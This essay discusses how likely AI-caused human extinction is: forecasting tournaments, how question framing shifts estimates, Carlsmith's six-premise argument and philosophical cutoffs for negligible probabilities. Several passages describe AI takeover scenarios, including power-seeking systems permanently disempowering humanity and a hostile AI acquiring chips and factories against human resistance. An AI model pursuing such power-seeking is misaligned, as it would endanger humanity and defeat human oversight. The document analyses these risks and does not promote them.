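A person who gave both of the superforecasters' figures for extinction by 2100, 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, could not consistently put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%. At that level, worlds with AGI by 2070 would contribute 22.5% × 1%, or 0.225%, which is her entire overall estimate. If she later became sure that AGI would arrive by 2070, she would have to raise her overall estimate to 1% unless she also changed her mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

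However, some of the rise may reflect the risk of nuclear war and disease rather than AI. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%.

When both groups assumed AGI, the experts' median estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without that assumption. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after AGI existed.

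### Below the median

Some superforecasters gave figures far below the median. The highest superforecaster answer on AI-caused extinction by 2100 was roughly 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero, even though the organisers had selected them all for the same skill.

The lowest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion. At that probability, AI-caused extinction by 2100 would be more than 100,000 times less likely than the kind of asteroid impact LeCun compared it to. It is hard to see what evidence about AI could justify so much confidence, and the forecaster may simply have meant "no".

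Across all groups, 163 participants answered the question for 2100. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, put the chance at exactly zero. Judging by the published distribution, about eight more gave a positive number below one in a million. That makes roughly 15 of the 163, or one in eleven, who gave a figure below one in a million for the rest of the century. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million, so at least half of them gave that figure or less.

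Some participants who answered zero may have meant "too small to bother with", while others may have believed that extinction is impossible. One participant later recalled a teammate who argued that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Participants have also complained online that some teammates contributed little to the discussion, or gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which breaks the laws of probability. These anecdotes come from a few teams, but they are a reason not to give the most extreme answers much weight.

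The AI experts disagreed widely too. Apart from two very low outliers, their answers for 2100 were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 ranged over about ten orders of magnitude. Excluding zeros, the middle 90% of all participants' answers for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

Because the forecasts vary so widely, the group's result depends on how one combines them. An ordinary average depends mostly on the highest forecasts. If one forecaster gives 2% and another gives one in 100 billion, someone who trusts them equally gets an average of about 1%, and replacing the lower figure with zero would hardly change it. To treat the chance as negligible, she would have to be nearly certain that the first forecaster was wrong.

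A geometric mean, found by multiplying n answers together and taking the nth root, gives tiny answers much more influence. In this example it would be about one in two million. But for the tournament's participants as a whole, it comes to about 0.4% by 2100, leaving out answers of zero because a single zero would make the whole product zero. That is still far above one in a million, because too few participants gave very low answers.

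Low estimates from named people outside the tournament are rare, partly because sceptics often refuse to give a number. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% (one in 200,000) by 2120. The philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed for a figure in 2021, gave 0.00002% (one in five million) by 2070. That is about 11,000 times lower than the 0.225% median above, but 20,000 times higher than the lowest positive answer in the tournament.

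### The sceptics' reasons

The most common argument against extinction in the teams' summaries was that killing everyone would be difficult. Under the tournament's definition, even 5,000 survivors would have meant that humanity was not extinct. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara alone, and that some ten thousand people belong to tribes that have no contact with the rest of the world and do not depend on it. Another team argued that an AI system fighting humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, since neither could threaten it.

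This argument is good for a system that kills people because they stand in its way, but weaker if people die as a side effect of something else the system is doing. Humans have wiped out many species that posed no threat to them, often by clearing the land where those species lived. Other participants similarly suggested that AI systems might use up resources people need, cool the planet for their own purposes, or fight each other with humans caught in between.

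Survivors in remote places would also not rule out an existential catastrophe, since civilisation might never recover.

Sceptics also expected people to fight back. They argued that a hostile system would need chips, mines and factories before it could manage without humans, and that the armed forces of several major powers would try to stop it in the meantime. Some participants expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Their opponents replied that governments and companies would hand over control because AI would be much more efficient, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

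The remaining doubts were about the technology. Several teams said that experts had previously predicted human-level AI too early, and that deep learning, the method behind current systems, might never produce it without a further breakthrough. One superforecaster recalled that many of his colleagues suspected the recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to earlier disappointments. The forecasters submitted their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

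Together these arguments can justify an estimate well below the experts' 3%. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI this century, a 5% chance that AGI would then cause a catastrophe, and a 5% chance that the catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Her overall estimate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. To reach one in a million, she would have to lower it by a factor of 500, for example by being far more confident that AI could never cause a catastrophe.

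### Why months of argument changed so little

The organisers had expected the debate to bring people's estimates closer together. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants disagreed about AI-caused extinction nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) found little convergence on any of the major risks, and the largest disagreement was about AI.

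The format may have been partly to blame, because participants had 59 questions to discuss and only limited time for each. The superforecaster who remembered his colleagues' talk of hype thought the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted almost three months. He would have preferred to focus on the few questions that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI might go from human-level to superhuman abilities.

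But the participants also lacked evidence that could settle the argument. Superforecasters and experts disagreed sharply about 2100 but often gave similar forecasts for the next few years, so if those forecasts come true by 2030, neither side has a reason to change its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) did not settle the argument either, because it found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

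The organisers have also suggested a psychological explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms their existing views, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This could explain why the high forecasts did not fall, though it does less to explain why sceptics kept theirs.

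In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and AI as the only subject. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, and the concerned side had 11 subject experts. The sceptics gave a median probability of 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 20%.

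Their definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than the usual one. It covered only extinction and a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not have counted, so the sceptics' 0.12% is an estimate for extinction or something close to it.

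Neither side changed its estimate much. Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and especially for ones that would be resolved within a few years. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides only from about 20 percentage points to about 19.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate was a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's was 40%. Because this question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, the answers don't show how likely the sceptics thought extinction would be after 2100. But they do show that a person can give extinction a 0.12% chance this century and still regard AI as a serious danger in the long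 run.

### The 2026 panel

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the first wave of questions, the superforecasters' most common prediction was that AI would be the most important technology of the decade. By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, it was that AI would be the technology of the century. Most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median arrival date of 2050. Evidently, fewer forecasters now accept the argument that AI is mostly hype, which helped to keep the 2022 estimates low.

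In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

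The difference was greater in the near term. For 2030, rapid progress raised the median more than twelvefold, to 1%. The experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

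For this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute published superforecaster medians only on other questions. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, of a much smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, so superforecasters are not generally more relaxed about AI than experts. But such an event could happen without bringing humanity any closer to extinction, so the 70% is not an update to the 2022 extinction figures.

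The experts' 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, even those that assume rapid progress, are lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. This doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried, because the two groups had different members and the tournament's figure came from only 30 people. The 2022 question also covered all rates of progress together.

The published results of the ninth wave include no forecast of extinction, but we can make a rough guess by applying the 2022 ratios of extinction to catastrophe, from one in 21 to one in four, to the 2026 catastrophe forecasts. This gives an extinction risk by 2100 of 0.1% to 0.5% if progress is slow, and 0.5% to 2.5% if it is rapid. No panel member gave those numbers, and today's forecasters might see the relation between catastrophe and extinction differently. But to put the risk at one in a million, even with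 slow progress, they would have to believe that only one AI catastrophe in 20,000 would end in extinction.

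## Can probabilities this small be estimated at all?

The 2022 tournament's organisers also surveyed the public. Changing how they asked the question produced a median estimate of AI-caused extinction far below any in the tournament.

### Percentages and odds

In the first survey, 912 college graduates gave their answers as percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. The organisers then surveyed the same group again, showing them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (one in two), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (one in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (one in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction from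 any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, gave these results in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*).

The estimate for AI dropped by a factor of 600,000, though the organisers had told respondents nothing new about AI. Someone who treats chances below one in a million as negligible would conclude that respondents thought the danger far too large to ignore when they answered in percentages, but negligible when they answered in odds. Only AI's share of the total danger stayed about the same, at two-fifths in the first survey and half in the second.

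Asking for percentages probably raises estimates, because people use percentages for everyday things like elections and rain, and many will regard any single-digit percentage as tiny. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling an interviewer she had to be an optimist about AI and then putting the chance of extinction at about 15%. But showing people a list of rare events can lower their estimates. When the organisers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

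Telling people the probability of a comparable rare event can sometimes improve their estimates. Rodriguez, who hosts the podcast, guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. Karger also describes early results from a few hundred people in which some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate answers than others. Researchers can check guesses like Rodriguez's against death records, but they can't check estimates of extinction this way.

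By September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. The effect on them would probably be smaller, because most of the experts had considered the subject before the tournament and the superforecasters were comfortable with very small numbers, as their median of one in a million for 2030 shows. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. The superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 would fall to one in a million if divided by 3,800, and the experts' 3% would if divided by 30,000.

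A forecaster's past accuracy can't show which kind of answer to trust. Suppose she gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a one-in-a-million chance. If she is right, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, there is still a 90% chance that none happens, so her record would probably look perfect in both cases.

### Carlsmith's six premises

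Dividing the question into parts can reduce reliance on a single guess. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (which need not involve extinction) by 2070. He divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

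| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that sometimes would | 40% |
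| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all the premises hold:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Breaking the estimate into six probabilities makes it easier to see how far a sceptic would have to lower them to reach one in a million. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's figures is about 61%, and it would have to fall to 10%, since 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. A sceptic who accepted five of the figures, and doubted only that the power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity, would have to cut Carlsmith's 40% for that step to about one in 130,000.

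Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Nate Soares put the probability of catastrophe above 75%, while David Thorstad put it at 0.00002% by 2070, more than six orders of magnitude lower. Thorstad's figure corresponds to multiplying six premises with an average probability of just under 8%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Dividing the question into premises did not make the reviewers agree, but it helped readers see where they disagreed.

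Critics also dispute whether long products like this come out too low or too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they tend to be too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump roughly even odds at each, which came to about 2%, and Trump won. A candidate who had survived five stages would have been much stronger than Trump appeared at the start, so his odds in the sixth should have been much better than even. A list of stages can also omit routes that reach the same outcome while skipping a stage. Terrorists could use AI to design a plague without any AI system seeking power, so Carlsmith's 5% does not cover that danger.

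But the product will be too high if people are reluctant to give any single premise a very low probability. If someone assigns 20% to each of three premises that should get 5%, the product will be 64 times too high.

Both errors can come from habitually choosing middling numbers. If six premises should each get 99%, their joint probability is 94%, but an author who cautiously gave each one 80% would get only 26%. An author who knew nothing about the premises and gave each one 50% would get 12.5% from three premises, 1.6% from six and about one in a million from twenty. Since the author chooses how many premises to use, the product is trustworthy only if there is good evidence for the individual figures.

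### The forecasters' record since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of an original 172. The questions covered subjects from carbon capture to AI benchmarks. Overall, superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, while the experts' median forecast was $65 million. The experts were closer, since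 GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably cost at least $60 million to train.

These two results favour the experts, but comparing forecasts this early puts sceptics at a disadvantage. Rapid progress can immediately prove their slower forecasts wrong, while a forecast of rapid progress can't be proved wrong until its date has passed.

The results are also better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about whether it would kill everyone. They might move a superforecaster's estimate towards the 1% that her group gave on the assumption of AGI by 2070. To go higher, she would need some reason to think AGI itself is more dangerous, and an AI winning a maths medal is very weak evidence of that.

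Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, has not claimed that their skill extends to extreme risks. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, had accused the superforecasting programme of using sports-like tournaments to judge such risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this was never its goal. They had designed the programme to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that resolved quickly. In their account, they try to predict as many events as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb will accept many false alarms to notice a danger to a whole system.

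Superforecasters therefore have no record of accuracy on extinction like the one that earned them the title. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to fill part of this gap by comparing participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Anyone who has to make decisions about AI before 2050 will not have the full results.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

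Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by counting past impacts or calculating orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable set of past cases for AI-caused extinction, and no theory precise enough to calculate its probability. That leaves personal judgement, and they deny that forecasters have any "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches more credible than other people's (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

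They also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids a company to train a new model, the company can demand reasons, and somebody's private guess of 10% gives it nothing to examine.

The tournament provides some evidence for their view of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, although knowing about machine learning should not help anyone estimate the risk of nuclear war. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, a forecaster's estimate for AI partly reflects a general outlook she had before considering the arguments.

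Ordinary scoring would not correct a forecaster who overestimated rare disasters. The widely used Brier score penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives 1% to an event whose true chance is one in a million will almost certainly receive a penalty of 0.0001, so she could repeat the mistake for years without scoring noticeably worse than other forecasters.

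Karger replies that policy relies on probabilities even when people refuse to state them. Legislators who hold hearings on extinction already assume that the risk is large enough to deserve their time, and stating a number lets others see and dispute that assumption. He also suggests that people may not need to agree on the number, since two people whose estimates differ tenfold might both want AI companies to be liable for harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

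Uncertainty about a probability is also no reason to think it is small. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", but the belief that extinction is too improbable to consider is a hunch too. If the methods for estimating the risk are as poor as Narayanan and Kapoor think, an estimate of one in a million is as unreliable as an estimate of 10%.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who must justify themselves when nobody knows the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on those who want to restrict AI development. Someone who thinks developers are imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it would place it on the developers. Better forecasts might narrow this dispute but could not resolve it, because it is about what governments and companies owe the public.

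### Estimates from language models

Someone looking for a more impartial forecaster might ask an AI system. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the general version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, from 33 developers. He asked it in November 2026, five times at each setting for how much reasoning a model does before answering. At the default settings, the median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023.

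Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent, which makes their close agreement less impressive. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which may well include this very question and the published answers to it, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Treating the results as 241 new estimates of 10% would therefore count the same sources many times.

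Newer models' answers were closer together than older models' but no higher, as one would also expect if developers were training them on more of the same material. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, and this is harder to explain as repetition of training material. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Kauk warns that price is an imperfect measure of capability. A more capable model might also reproduce the literature on AI risk more faithfully without containing any better information about the risk.

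Kauk asked the models for a number between 0 and 1 and gave them no examples of rare events. He did not test whether the odds format would lower their answers as it had lowered the public's.

### When the argument may be wrong

A different problem affects very low estimates in particular. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if her argument is sound. She may have relied on a mistaken theory or left something out of her model, or she may have made an error in the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then

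P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a safety study puts the chance that an experiment will destroy the earth at one in a billion, and there is a 1% chance that the study contains a serious mistake. Suppose too that, if the study turned out to be worthless, a reasonable person would put the danger at one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

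or one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the study's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong. A study that gave one in a trillion would leave the total practically unchanged. To make the experiment look safer, its authors would have to reduce the chance of a mistake, perhaps by asking another team to reach the result by a different method.

Expert calculations of this kind sometimes fail. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about as much energy as six million tons of TNT, but it released as much as 15 million tons would, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Ord and colleagues apply their argument to the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and conclude that the problem is serious for catastrophic risks.

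High estimates are much less sensitive to such mistakes. If an argument implies a 10% chance of extinction but has a 90% chance of being wrong, it still adds 1 percentage point to the total probability. Allowing for error therefore lowers this estimate by at most a factor of ten, whereas it can raise a tiny estimate by a factor of thousands.

The tournament's sceptics mostly relied on informal arguments, which are more likely to contain mistakes than a physicist's calculation. Someone might put AI-caused extinction this century at one in a million because she is convinced that armies would stop a hostile system and that remote communities would survive it. If she accepts a 5% chance that this reasoning is wrong, and would put the risk at 1% in that case, her overall estimate should be about one in 2,000.

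A flaw in an argument for safety does not make anything dangerous, so the possibility of error is not enough by itself to establish a risk. A person also needs positive evidence for the probability she falls back on if the argument fails. The 1% is open to question, and in the example of the experiment nothing supported the figure of one in 1,000. If the danger without the study were one in 10 million, the total would be only about twice what the study gave. Nor can every wild claim be given a substantial probability just because one can imagine being wrong to dismiss it. There are countless incompatible stories about how the world will end next year, and if 2,000 of them each had at least one chance in 1,000, the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

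### Averaging over forecasters who disagree

For AI, other people's forecasts are one source of such evidence. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in the reasoning of a forecaster who puts extinction by 2100 at one in a million, and 10% confident in the reasoning behind the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The same formula gives her

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00038,

or about one in 2,600. Even to get as low as two in a million, she would have to reduce her confidence in the superforecasters' figure to about one in 3,800.

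Shendruk objects that combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. The reader's 90% and 10% are guesses too. If the reader gave a weight of one in 1,000 to a crank who was certain that AI would kill everyone, her estimate could not be lower than one in 1,000, however careful the other forecasters were. With a geometric mean, an extreme sceptic could dominate the estimate instead. She also should not count every forecaster as a separate source, since many have read the same few estimates.

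These are good reasons to give the crank almost no weight. The superforecasters are harder to dismiss, because researchers chose them for their accuracy on other questions and most of them were sceptical about the danger. To ignore their median, the reader would have to be more than 99.9% sure that it was far too high, on a subject where Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has good grounds for any number.

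The wording experiment might give a critic better grounds. The superforecasters, like the public, may have given a much lower figure if the organisers had asked for odds. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the format inflated their median of 0.38% several thousandfold and that it had no effect. Averaging the two cases gives her an estimate of about 0.19%, or roughly one in 530.

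## How small must a probability be before philosophers would ignore it?

Calling an estimated probability negligible requires a cutoff. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed cutoffs since the eighteenth century, and the highest is more than 100 billion times the lowest. Others reject cutoffs and argue that no chance is too small to count if the outcome would be good or bad enough.

### Why anyone wants a cutoff

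The search for a cutoff grew out of a puzzle about a coin game, now known as the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. She has a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, an eighth chance of $8 and so on, so her expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. Someone who always maximises expected winnings should give everything she owns for a single game. Yet the philosopher Ian Hacking thought that few people would pay even $25, an estimate that many commentators share, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

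Daniel Bernoulli, who published the puzzle in 1738, answered that an extra dollar is worth less to a player the richer she already is. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that the puzzle returns if the prize is something that may not lose value this way, such as days of life. Lives saved may be another example, since many people think saving two million lives is twice as good as saving one million.

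If value has no upper limit, maximising expected value leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. Fanaticism also applies to harms, so a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome is worse than a certain, moderate loss. Pascal's mugging is the best-known illustration.

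The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it works best in the long run, because a gambler's average winnings over many gambles will almost certainly be close to their expected value. Kosonen replies with a story in which Satan offers humanity a tiny chance of a vast paradise every fifty years. Each time the gamble fails, everyone on earth suffers fifty years of torment. The paradise is so large that an expected-value maximiser accepts all 20 million offers. Humanity then almost certainly suffers for a billion years and gains nothing, so in this case the long-run argument favours refusing.

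One way to avoid this problem is to put an upper limit on value, as the standard axioms of decision theory require. But then saving some very large number of people for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, which Kosonen finds ethically troubling. The main alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold.

### How discounting works

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the game and was Daniel's cousin, proposed such a limit. He wrote that "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected", even if they promise a great deal. The philosopher Bradley Monton named the method Nicolausian discounting in a 2019 paper, according to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. In the simplest version, a person ignores every outcome less probable than a chosen cutoff, raises the remaining probabilities in proportion so that they add up to 1, and calculates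 the expected value as usual.

Suppose a £20 raffle ticket gives a one-in-20,000 chance of £1 million and a one-in-ten chance of £100. The ordinary calculation is

(1/20,000 × £1,000,000) + (1/10 × £100) = £50 + £10 = £60,

so the ticket is worth buying. With a cutoff of one in 10,000, the top prize drops out, the chance of winning £100 rises from 10% to 10.0005%, and the ticket is worth about £10. If the organisers increased the top prize to £1 billion, the ordinary value would jump to £50,010, while the discounted value would stay at £10. With a cutoff of one in a million, the top prize would count in full and both methods would give the same answer.

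In the coin game, each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the discounted value depends on how many of these outcomes are likely enough to count. With a cutoff of one in 10,000, 13 of them count, and the game is worth about $13.

### Buffon's healthy man

The figure of one in 10,000 comes from the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon. He derived it from the fear of death in a 1777 essay, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. Mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Buffon reasoned that a healthy man of that age does not fear dying that day, so any equal or smaller probability "must be regarded as zero". He applied the same rule to hope, arguing that a man with one ticket in a lottery of one prize and ten thousand blanks has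 no reason to hope.

Daniel Bernoulli liked the method but suggested a smaller number, one in 100,000, because the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. Buffon conceded only that the odds for a healthy man might be a little better than 10,000 to 1. Condorcet settled on one in 144,768. Kosonen reports that this was the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought nobody would worry about.

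The historian Edward Gibbon accepted that people ignore such chances but denied that this makes it reasonable to ignore them. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, he called their courage "the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery with ten thousand named tickets that picked one person for immediate death, and asked whether anyone named on a ticket would feel completely at ease.

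Buffon's healthy man also faces the same risk every day, and a one-in-10,190 daily chance of dying comes to about 3.5% over a year. That is high enough to be a good reason to make a will. A risk that is small enough to ignore for an afternoon may still be too large to ignore when planning for the next ten years.

### Lower cutoffs

The mathematician Émile Borel wrote in 1943 that people must treat sufficiently improbable events "as if they were impossible", as quoted in the collection *Félix E Borel* (2019). He set different thresholds for different kinds of problem, and TalkOrigins, a website about evolution and creationism, describes how he arrived at them. Before the Second World War, traffic in Paris killed people at a rate of one in a million, and since Parisians still went out, Borel treated that probability as negligible on a human scale. For a terrestrial scale, he divided it by the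 world's population, which he took to be about a billion, and got one in 10¹⁵. He used a cosmic scale for the possibility that physical laws such as Newton's might be wrong.

Creationists later turned Borel's rule into a supposed law that anything less likely than one in 10⁵⁰ can never happen. According to *Borel's Law*, he meant it as a rule of thumb for particular problems.

Nicholas Smith introduced the term "rationally negligible probabilities" but doesn't say how small a probability must be to count as one. His *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) addresses the Pasadena game, which is related to the coin game but has no single expected value. According to Kosonen, Smith thinks that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to, and that the cutoff can vary with the situation. He also suggests that the cutoff may not apply to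 gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. That would exclude most practical decisions, including a choice between policies under which humanity either survives or dies out.

Monton is stricter, because he thinks people ought to ignore very small probabilities. His own cutoff is roughly one in two quadrillion, about the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row. He allows each person to choose a different cutoff, within reason. Kosonen accepts this for a person's own preferences but finds it less plausible in ethics, where the question is what is better for everyone.

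The table shows what each cutoff implies for the coin game. It also shows how many expected deaths a person could ignore if an event with a probability just below the cutoff would kill all 8.3 billion people alive.

| Cutoff | Proposed by | Value of the coin game | Expected deaths ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | $13 | 830,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli | $16 | 83,000 |
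| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | $17 | 57,000 |
| 1 in a million | Borel, human scale | $19 | 8,300 |
| 1 in a quadrillion | Borel, terrestrial scale | $49 | 0.000008 |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | $50 | 0.000004 |

Buffon's cutoff differs from Monton's partly because they had different purposes. Buffon wanted to know which fears and hopes should affect a sensible man in daily life. Modern authors mainly want to stop unlimited payoffs from dominating every decision, and almost any cutoff does that. Lowering the cutoff by eleven orders of magnitude raises the price of the coin game only from $13 to $50. But a high cutoff would rule out many precautions that people have good reason to take, as the last column shows.

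All these cutoffs treat guesses the same as known chances, such as those of coin tosses. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes the two. Fifty tails in a row has a definite chance, but a person who is unsure which model of the world is right has to average the probabilities her models give. She might round a tiny average down to zero because she doesn't trust it, a reason that wouldn't apply to the coin. This kind of rounding has no fixed cutoff because it depends on how good her evidence is.

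Any cutoff can be criticized as arbitrary. Whether a risk falls below the cutoff can also depend on how finely the risk is divided into separate outcomes, a problem Pruss (2022) illustrates in *How to discount small probabilities* with a game of many small prizes.

### Which of Borel's scales fits extinction?

The human and terrestrial scales are nine orders of magnitude apart, so it matters which one applies to extinction. The cosmic scale is the easiest to set aside because it concerns whether laws of nature might fail, and human extinction would not break any.

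The argument for using the human scale is that extinction would be a single event. Borel's division by the world's population makes sense for separate accidents. If a billion people each run a one-in-a-million risk, about a thousand of them will die. For the chance of any death to be as low as one in a million, each person's risk would have to be one in a quadrillion. In an extinction, everyone dies together, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is also a one-in-a-million chance that anyone dies from it, and each person's own risk is no greater than the Parisian's.

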